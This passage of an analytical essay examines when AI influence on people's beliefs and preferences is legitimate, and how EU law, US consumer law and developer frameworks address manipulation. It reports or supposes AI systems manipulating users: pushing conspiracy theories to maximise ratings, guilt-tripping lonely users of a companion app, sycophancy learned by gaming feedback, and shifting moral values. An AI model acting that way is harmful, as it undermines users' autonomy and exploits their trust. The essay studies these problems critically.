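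Pettigrew considers asking people both before and after a nudge. This would block the adoption nudge, but he doesn't think it solves the problem. His own approach gives weight to the values of all the selves in a person's life. In a simplified example, someone now scores a childless life at 10 and adopting at 6. If they became a parent, they would score adopting at 16, and if they stayed childless, they would still score that life at 10. With equal weights, adopting gets (6 + 16) / 2 = 11, which is higher than the 10 for staying childless. If the present self has four fifths of the weight, adopting gets only 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 16 = 8.

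The result therefore depends on the weights and on whether a parent's 16 means the same as a childless person's 16. Paul objects both to comparing the two scores and to treating one's future self like another person. An AI system that maximised such a total could also raise it by changing people so that they give higher scores.

### Four rules for an AI system

A developer who wants an AI system to respect changing preferences has to put some answer into its objective. Scoring each step by the person's current or final state of mind rewards the system for converting Bob to conspiracy theories. Carroll and colleagues also examine these alternatives:

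| Whose wants count | What happens to Bob | What happens to Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial self's | The system leaves him alone | It pushes him into poetry | People can't change their minds |
| Those the person would have had without the system | It leaves him alone | It pushes him into poetry | It can't help people improve on those wants |
| A privileged set | Depends on the set | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set |
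| Every reachable self's, with a veto for each | It leaves him alone | It leaves him alone | It may permit almost nothing |

Judging by initial wants protects Bob only because he doesn't start out as a conspiracy theorist. If he did, the system would keep him one, and would pull him back if he began to drift away. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's wants at the start might go on encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would later have questioned. Measuring his wants again may not help, because the chatbot may already have entrenched them.

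A standard based on the wants a person would have developed naturally helps a patient who would have questioned his habits anyway, but not one who needed the therapist's help to question them. A stricter version, which forbids any change to how a person's wants would have developed, would rule out much of therapy.

The privileged set might be what someone would want if they knew more and reasoned better. The difficulty, as with Lukes's similar idea of "real interests", is that someone must decide what those wants are. Even if they choose well, the person may not keep those wants. For example, if the earlier Derek's wants are privileged, the system satisfies them by making him a poet who no longer shares them.

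The last rule in the table allows a strategy π only if every state of mind θ that the system could bring about prefers it to inaction, π₀, or is indifferent:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π₀) for every reachable θ

Among the strategies that pass, the system picks one where no self could do better without another doing worse. This permits lessons that a pupil likes a little now and a great deal later. But if the pupil scores lessons at −1 today and would score them at +50 as an adult, the pupil's present self can veto school. The rule also gives a veto to selves that nobody would want to create. If a system could turn someone into a fanatic who hates doctors, that fanatic's objection would count against ordinary medical advice.

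Carroll and colleagues observe that if the system had shown Bob evidence against a prejudice, rather than showing him conspiracy theories, both Bobs might give the same scores as before, yet its influence would look like education and seem acceptable. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about people whose moral judgements shift between rounds of feedback. An AI system should follow the shift if they have worked out what they think, and perhaps ignore it if their answers merely fluctuate, so developers need to know what caused the shift.

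### How the change came about

If we can't tell from the scores whether a change was legitimate, we might be able to tell from how it was made. Suppose two workers go from valuing a union's success at 10 to valuing it at 4, one after long arguments with a colleague and the other after months of reading a feed that their employer secretly arranged. Most people would object only to the second change. There are several explanations for this, and each has exceptions.

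**Influence is more likely to be legitimate if the influencer could disclose the method.** The employer probably couldn't, because the feed would stop working. But disclosure doesn't always protect people. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that chatbots made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on the condition, and that the shifts lasted 14 days. It also cites a study in which biased writing assistants changed people's attitudes even after a warning about the bias. The DISARM warnings worked much better, perhaps because they identified the tactic and aim of each reply. Some harmless methods also work only if they are undisclosed, as when a friend keeps the conversation light to take someone's mind off a loss.

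**One test of legitimacy is whether the target can examine the influence and refuse it.** Small children can't when their parents teach them to share. Adults may be able to and still not resist, as with the people who wrote with a slanted assistant.

Whether people have alternatives does not settle whether it is legitimate to change their beliefs and wants. A worker who could read another newspaper may have no reason to look for one, so the alternative may not protect him. A village with a single school gives its pupils no alternative, but the teacher does them no wrong by teaching arithmetic well.

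**Whether the person can undo the change** does not determine whether it is legitimate. Teaching people to read is legitimate, even though nobody can unlearn how to read. Bob's conversion is easy to undo, but that does not make it acceptable.

**One test is whether the person would endorse how the change came about.** This is better than asking whether they like the result, since a worker might be content without a union and still resent the feed that changed their mind. But a cult's methods can pass this test if it teaches its members that breaking a person's will is a kindness. The test can also rule out legitimate changes, since someone who loses their faith after an honest argument may wish they had never heard it.

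Sharma and colleagues turned this last idea into instructions for an automated rater. It looked for users who said that the AI had talked them into a moral position, who adopted its framing and later rejected it, or who resented having deferred to it. The rater was told not to count regret that users didn't connect to the AI. These are sensible precautions against false alarms, but the rater could detect only changes that people noticed and rejected. If a system changed someone completely, that person would have no complaint for the rater to find, which is the same difficulty Lukes had with contentment.

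It may be most useful to ask whether people can slow, stop or redirect a change while it is happening. The music student can leave the class, but the worker can't stop a change they don't know about. People can also sensibly give up this control for a while, as Alice did when she told her assistant to refuse her later requests. It matters that she chose the restriction herself and that it is temporary. An assistant that held her to it for the rest of her life would have too much power over her, even if she became much healthier.

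### Standards for changing beliefs

Beliefs are easier to judge than wants, because one can often check them against the world. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) proposes standards for AI systems that gather, judge and pass on knowledge. The standards include competence, honesty about its limits, and claims that others can test and rebut.

Accuracy is the first requirement, but it is not enough. The urn experiment showed how selected facts can mislead, and even sound arguments can do harm if a fact is missing. In El-Sayed and colleagues' example, someone is persuaded to give a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

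Giving two sides equal space is misleading when the evidence favours one of them. Marchal and colleagues want a system to explain why a debate exists, for example because data are lacking or people interpret the data differently. It should also recognise when scientists have reached a firm consensus despite a loud fringe.

Confidence should match the evidence. If someone is 80 per cent sure of each of 100 claims, about 80 should be true. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that people became more confident, but no closer to the truth, when an AI chose information to fit their existing hypothesis. Someone who suspects that a diet works and asks for success stories will get plenty even if the diet is useless.

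Visible sources let people check for such problems. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a finished answer that shows no doubt, conflict or evidence makes its reader passive, even if it is correct. Marchal and colleagues want systems to supply, on request, their evidence, the weight they gave to conflicting sources and the conditions under which their conclusions would no longer hold. They also warn that current models often give a plausible explanation for an answer they had already reached. A list of sources may therefore reassure people without showing them how the system reached its answer.

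The last standard is that people should remain able to judge for themselves. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) describes a hypothetical doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed, and stops considering her own reasons. Users may assume that the system has already taken their reasons into account, which they would be less likely to assume of a human expert. Everyone depends on experts for most of what they know, so a more realistic aim than full independence is that the doctor can still notice when the diagnosis doesn't fit the patient. She may lose that skill if she never uses it.

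### Correcting people who did not ask

In 1991 the philosopher Alvin Goldman used the term "epistemic paternalism" for controlling what people learn, without asking them, so that they form more accurate beliefs. A judge does this by keeping jurors from hearing about a defendant's past crimes. A chatbot that corrects a false belief is a milder case, because it adds information instead of withholding it.

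*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) gives a chatbot credit for correcting a user's false beliefs. In its test, a simulated user sends a paragraph of information that contains one false statement, but doesn't ask for anything. The reasoning is that misinformed people may act against their own goals, so correcting them supports their agency even if it contradicts them. For example, someone planning a trip who wrongly believes they don't need a visa would surely want to know that they do.

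People are warier of an AI that takes sides. In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18 per cent of respondents opposed AI that actively advances a position. Some wanted it to "leave the decision to the human". Others distrusted its biases but disagreed about whether these were Western, left-wing or right-wing. These objections apply more to pressing a conclusion than to mentioning the visa. A chatbot can point out an error once, show its evidence and drop the subject.

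Conspiracy theories are a harder case because people may care about them a great deal. The participants in the debunking experiments had agreed to discuss their theories, which makes a long rebuttal easier to defend. It would be hard to defend a chatbot giving such a rebuttal to someone who had asked for a recipe, even if every word were true. Using deceit to debunk theories would also gain little, since GPT-4o did almost as well when it had to be accurate. Lies would also give people a good reason to distrust the next correction.

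Polsby's objection to "false consciousness" is weaker for factual corrections, because the person can check them and show when they are wrong. The objection is stronger when the supposed error is moral. If a chatbot makes someone's moral judgements more lenient, there may be no fact showing that the earlier judgements were wrong, and the change then can't be defended as merely correcting a mistake.

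### When one adviser has millions of listeners

A friend with a slight political bias does nothing wrong by letting it show. Suppose a million people each ask a different friend about a ballot measure, and each friend's bias shifts that person's opinion by 1 point, for or against at random. The biases nearly cancel, and average opinion typically moves by about 0.001 points. If they all ask one chatbot with a 1-point bias, average opinion moves by 1 point, even though each conversation is no worse than a chat with a friend.

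The effect also reaches people who never used the chatbot, since they have to live with the result of the vote. A user's consent covers only the influence on that user. This seems to me the main problem that scale adds.

Scale also makes shared mistakes harder to find. Marchal and colleagues worry that systems with overlapping training data will favour the same ways of framing problems and weighing evidence, and that agents could produce material that looks like several independent sources. Friends who all asked the same system may take their agreement as confirmation, when hearing different things would have let them correct one another.

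Training can unintentionally narrow the range of answers a model gives. In Gârbacea's example, 60 per cent of raters prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer careful qualifications. A model that learns from their average will be direct with everybody, and a few thousand raters may set the style for billions of users. Personalising the answers would restore some variety, but it would also make a bias harder to spot, because no two users would see the same thing. Uniformity can also be good, as when everyone gets the same correct answer about which mushrooms are poisonous.

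People can argue back when a friend tries to persuade them, and they may change the friend's mind. But users can argue with a chatbot at length without affecting its developer's choices, and El-Sayed and colleagues note that no human reviews most of the conversations. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that people need recognised procedures for challenging decisions with serious consequences. It adds that satisfying people's preferences doesn't show that a system serves them if the system shaped those preferences. High ratings from a system's users are therefore a poor substitute for letting people contest how it works.

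### A budget for influence

Some recent proposals would set limits in advance. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) calls for explicit rules on how AI systems form and express beliefs, partly because they now give weight to who made an argument in inconsistent ways, without explaining how. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cover wants as well. Their model keeps beliefs separate from preferences and divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also separates what the system does from how designers make it present information, so that both can count as influence. A system would try to improve people's lives within these constraints:

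- It should not set a person's short-term wants against their deeper commitments.
- The person should endorse the course of events when looking back from the end.
- It should keep the total change in their preferences within a budget.
- It should not make the factual beliefs behind their preferences less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

Looking back from the end has the weakness that Bob and the adoptive parent exposed, so much depends on the budget. At each step t, one measures the distance between the person's expected preferences under the system's strategy and under a baseline, then adds up the distances:

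Σ d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀]) ≤ B

Here B is the budget and d measures distance. In this model θ covers only preferences. The baseline π₀ need not be inaction; for a tutoring system, it might be a human tutor.

The formula has some odd results. Suppose a system raises a pupil's interest in maths by 1 point above the baseline in the first week, and the interest lasts. The formula counts that point again every week, so a budget of 20 runs out after 20 weeks, while a one-week craze would use only 1. Kanwal and Tran add a limit intended to control the speed of change, but as written it caps how far a system can move someone from the baseline, however slowly. And because the formula compares expected preferences, a system that was equally likely to make someone more or less religious might use none of its budget.

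Better formulas could fix these problems. Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran admit that a rule that keeps people close to the wants they would otherwise have had can protect the wrong ones, such as an addiction. They also leave open the size of the budget and how to measure each kind of harm, but suggest that requirements should become stricter as a system's influence grows. That seems right, and it implies that a chatbot with a billion users needs tighter limits than a tutor with one pupil. But if the chatbot's developer alone chooses the baseline and the budget, users cannot contest the limits on the chatbot's power over them.

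## Laws and developers' rules on manipulation

A legislature can set limits on a chatbot that the developer cannot loosen, but it has to word them so that a regulator can tell when a company has broken them. Because people don't agree on what manipulation is, legislators mostly ban it only when it comes with something easier to prove, such as serious harm or a false claim about a product. Developers' own rules can go further, but developers enforce those rules themselves.

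### The European ban

The European Union's AI Act has the most direct ban on manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that seriously harm people through manipulation or deception. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits AI systems that seriously harm people by exploiting their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The first proposal banned only "subliminal techniques", so it would have applied to very little. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques.

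Both clauses have applied since 2 February 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but left these clauses alone, and their wording remains unchanged in December 2026. The amending text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adds two other bans to Article 5. One concerns AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. An independent guide, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, puts the maximum penalty for breaking an Article 5 ban at €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

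The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets each clause. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the clauses mean.

### A companion app that plays on guilt

Suppose a man who lives alone talks every evening to a companion app, in which an AI system plays the part of a friend. Whenever he says good night, it replies that it will be lonely and that everyone leaves it in the end. He usually stays for another half hour. The company has put the app on the European market, so the Act applies to it, but Article 5(1)(a) bans the app only if it meets all of these conditions:

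| Condition | What the Commission takes it to mean | The companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Probably meets it |
| Distorted behaviour | A substantial effect on what people do, intended or not | Meets it if many users stay who would have left |
| Impaired decision | A much reduced ability to make an informed and autonomous choice | Debatable |
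| Significant harm | Serious physical, psychological, financial or economic harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | Depends on what happens to users over time |

The man can read every word of the message, so it might not be manipulation on the hidden-influence account. The Commission's reading is broader and includes techniques that people notice but can't resist. Nobody needs to have planned the technique, either. The guidelines mention systems that pick up manipulation from their training data or learn it by gaming human feedback, as the model that encouraged harm in gullible users did. They exempt incidental manipulation if the company took suitable precautions. A company that trained its app on users' ratings and never checked what the app had learned would find it hard to use this exemption.

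The second condition requires a comparison with what people would otherwise have done. Suppose 30 per cent of users keep talking after an ordinary goodbye and 50 per cent do after the one that makes them feel guilty. Out of every 100 users, the second message then keeps about 20 who would otherwise have left. A company that tests its messages before adopting them may already have these figures. Regulators normally consider the average member of the group that a system targets, but they can consider one person if the manipulation is highly personalised.

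The third condition is harder to apply. The man knows what time it is and that he has work in the morning. The Commission says an informed decision also requires understanding how the system may be affecting one's behaviour, and he may not realise that the company uses the message because it works. If he does realise this and stays anyway because he feels bad, he seems to have enough information but too little self-control. The guidelines would cover him, since they refer to "informed and autonomous decisions". Article 5 itself mentions only informed decisions, and a court might apply that narrower wording.

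The guidelines' examples of psychological harm include a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may lead to suicidal behaviour. A companion app that is human-like in order to be more engaging is not banned, as long as it does not manipulate users in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. A year of lost sleep and neglected friends might count as significant harm, but one late night would not.

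The Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, but that the effect on each person must also be significant. If a million users each lose half an hour a night to an app, they lose 500,000 hours together, yet the app may still be legal because none of them is seriously harmed. This is a considerable gap in a law about products that influence many people slightly.

Article 5(1)(b) doesn't require an impaired decision, since the people it protects may already be less able to make an informed one. It wouldn't help the man, though, because the Commission says that loneliness can happen to anyone and so is not a "specific" social or economic situation. If the user were 14, his age would count. The guidelines warn about systems that simulate emotion and foster unhealthy attachment in children, and they recommend caution where the harm is uncertain. So the same message could be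 legal when the app sends it to a lonely adult but illegal when it sends it to a child.

### Influence that Article 5 allows

The ban's harm requirement also excludes some influence that many philosophers would call manipulation. One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover it because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the health benefit is large. For someone who thinks manipulation is wrong because it takes away people's control over their own choices, it would matter whether the smokers had agreed to the techniques.

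Secret political persuasion is probably not covered either. A chatbot given hidden instructions to argue against basic income has a covert aim, but a user it persuades has not obviously suffered physical, psychological, financial or economic harm. Under the guidelines, harm to society can add to these kinds of harm, but it is not clearly enough by itself.

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from "lawful persuasion", which is open about its aims and gives people accurate information that they can weigh for themselves. Lawful persuasion is close to rational persuasion, but it may also appeal to emotion. The guidelines also say that persuasion tends to benefit both sides, while manipulation often benefits only the manipulator. That is a poor test, because an honest charity canvasser raises money to help a third party, and a friend can manipulate someone for that person's own good. Recital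 29, an explanatory passage in the Act, says that common and lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

The Commission cites a consumer case in which the Court of Justice accepted that accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decision. An employer's chatbot that told workers only discouraging facts about a union might therefore be using a deceptive technique. But in the earlier example, the worker loses an expected gain of only 2 by staying out, which would hardly be significant harm. EU consumer law doesn't require significant harm, so it can cover milder cases, but it protects people as customers, not as workers or voters.

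### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) deals with changes in belief more directly. The Commission describes it as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the most advanced models. Developers who sign up to it must always assess four risks: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

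Harmful manipulation here means the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Before releasing a model, the developer must

- write scenarios in which the model could cause this harm;
- test the model, usually with the help of independent evaluators;
- estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable;
- if it is not, add safeguards and assess the risk again.

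The evaluators should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because people can sometimes remove or get around them. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is an appropriate testing time for most risks. That is about four weeks, half the length of the basic-income experiment and far too short to measure the effects of a year of daily conversations.

The Code lets each developer set its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it sets no common limit on how persuasive a model may be. In *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025), the European Partnership for Democracy argues that the Code's wording on democracy is too abstract to act on and should name concrete threats such as vote suppression. The companies that signed the Code are still working out the details. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*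 describes a meeting where they discussed how to define realistic test scenarios.

The rule again mostly doesn't cover the lonely man. He is not a high-stakes decision-maker, and one person is not a large population, although all the app's users together might be. The chapter also binds companies that develop models, while the maker of a companion app has often only licensed one. The word "strategic" may exclude flattery that nobody planned, though the Code lists a model's own tendency to manipulate as a source of risk.

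### American consumer law

The United States has no federal equivalent of Article 5. Regulators instead rely on the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and on similar state laws. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

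The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has used these rules, along with a law on online subscriptions, against deceptive design, or "dark patterns". In 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Such cases are fairly easy to prove because customers lose money and the FTC can count the steps it takes to cancel.

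For the companion app, the gap in American law is roughly the opposite of the one in European law. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be a substantial injury, so a million small losses might count. But emotional harm ordinarily does not make a practice unfair, so a user who pays for an extra month out of guilt has a better case than one who loses sleep. The company could also argue that users can avoid the injury by closing the app. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for responding to suicidal users and to remind children to take breaks, but it has not banned appeals to guilt as such.

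Tech Policy Press reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in October 2026, after Florida did so in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users. The first allegation concerns what the company told its customers, so the states could win on it without a court deciding whether ChatGPT manipulated anyone. A company that promised less about safety would be harder to sue on this ground, even if its chatbot behaved the same way.

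### What developers forbid

Developers have two kinds of rules. One covers how they assess, before release, what malicious users could do with a model, and the other covers how the model should behave.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) belongs to the first kind. It sets thresholds called Critical Capability Levels, including one for harmful manipulation that the company added in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would have to write a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) and get internal approval.

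The threshold therefore forbids releasing a very manipulative model without adequate safeguards, but not any particular manipulative act. A companion app's guilt trips would fall well below it. Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) connects it to its experiments on how often its model manipulates and how often people change, but the framework gives no figure from such tests that would count as crossing it. The company may also judge a release acceptable partly because rival models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards. That is reasonable for one company, but if every company reasoned this way, the weakest safeguards in the industry could set the standard. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

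OpenAI used to have a comparable rule. Under the first version of its framework, it would not release a model whose persuasion risk was still high after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer tracks persuasion. The company said it would instead address the risk through measures such as its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for regulators or for its ordinary rules, rather than as a core risk.

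In the behavioural rules of its October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI tells its models not to flatter users, steer them towards the model's own agenda, or encourage them to depend on the chatbot rather than on other people. It also forbids manipulation aimed at the political views of particular people or groups. These rules would forbid the companion app's message even if it harmed nobody.

Developers need rules based on both capability and behaviour. If a developer drops the capability test, the behavioural rule that remains is little help when somebody removes a model's safeguards, which is when the model's underlying ability to persuade matters most. But a capability test would probably not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update, because the problem was how the model behaved, not a new ability.

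Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models has the most detailed behavioural rules of the three. Claude may change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It may appeal to emotion or self-interest only where the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it may not exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude would be uncomfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, it should suspect that it is manipulating them. Anthropic also asks Claude to protect users' "epistemic autonomy", their ability to reach conclusions by their own reasoning. Claude should offer balanced views and be wary of promoting its own opinions, partly because it talks with so many people.

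A company that builds a product on Claude can give it a persona and restrict what it discusses, but may not have it manipulate users against their interests, which would rule out guilt-tripping them. Claude may still write a one-sided speech for a user who asks for one, because the honesty rules cover only what Claude sincerely asserts. So whether Claude should help someone persuade the public depends on how much harm that might do.

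None of these documents guarantees how a model will behave. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In the experiments on conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 promoted the theories when told to, whereas OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them. Tests like these are better evidence of a model's behaviour than its developer's rules are.

### A right not to be manipulated

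Cass Sunstein, one of the inventors of the nudge, argues for a right not to be manipulated in his book *Manipulation* (2025). He sees manipulation as a kind of trickery that does not respect people's capacity for reflective choice. He does not want courts to punish every instance of it. In an earlier article, *Manipulation as Theft*, he proposed that the law begin with particular practices, especially those that take people's money. He reasoned that theft should be illegal whether the thief uses force, lies or manipulation.

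Critics can object that such a right is too vague, a danger Sunstein himself sees. A surgeon who says that 90 per cent of patients survive could not be sure whether she had violated it. Banning specific practices avoids most of this problem. The Omnibus did this for sexual images, where a regulator has to establish what the system produces and whether the person consented, but not that anyone suffered significant harm. A similar rule could forbid companion apps from responding to a goodbye with an appeal to guilt. But the company could switch to another trick, such as having the app hint at a secret it will share if the user stays. Legislators would have to keep adding to the list of banned practices or add a general ban, which would bring back some of the vagueness.

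Free speech protections make manipulation harder to regulate in politics than in sales. The American constitution does not protect misleading advertising, but it strongly protects political speech, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. A right not to be manipulated could probably force a company to make cancelling easy. It would be much harder to use against a campaign's chatbot, and for good reason, because a government that could decide which political arguments are manipulative could use that power against its opponents.

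The third difficulty is proving that the message changed a particular user's choice. Suppose again that the app's message raises the share of users who stay from 30 to 50 per cent, and that it drives nobody away. Of the 50 users in every 100 who stay, 20 do so because of the message, but nobody can tell which 20. Each of the 50 therefore has a 40 per cent chance of being one of them. If a civil court had no other evidence and asked whether the message more likely than not changed the user's choice, it would reject all 50 claims, although 20 were justified. If the message raised the share to 70 per cent, each user's chance would be 40/70, or 57 per cent, and all 70 could win, including the 30 who would have stayed anyway.

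A regulator doesn't have this problem, because it can fine the company or order it to stop based on the difference between the groups. The right would therefore be easier to enforce through regulators than through individual lawsuits, particularly if companies had to keep their own test results and hand them over.

A legislature could also let people sue without proving any loss, as English law does for trespass. This would fit the view that manipulation wrongs people even when it does them good, and it would cover the smokers whom the Commission's guidelines leave out. But the court would then have only the definition of manipulation to go by, so this would make sense only for practices that the law describes precisely.
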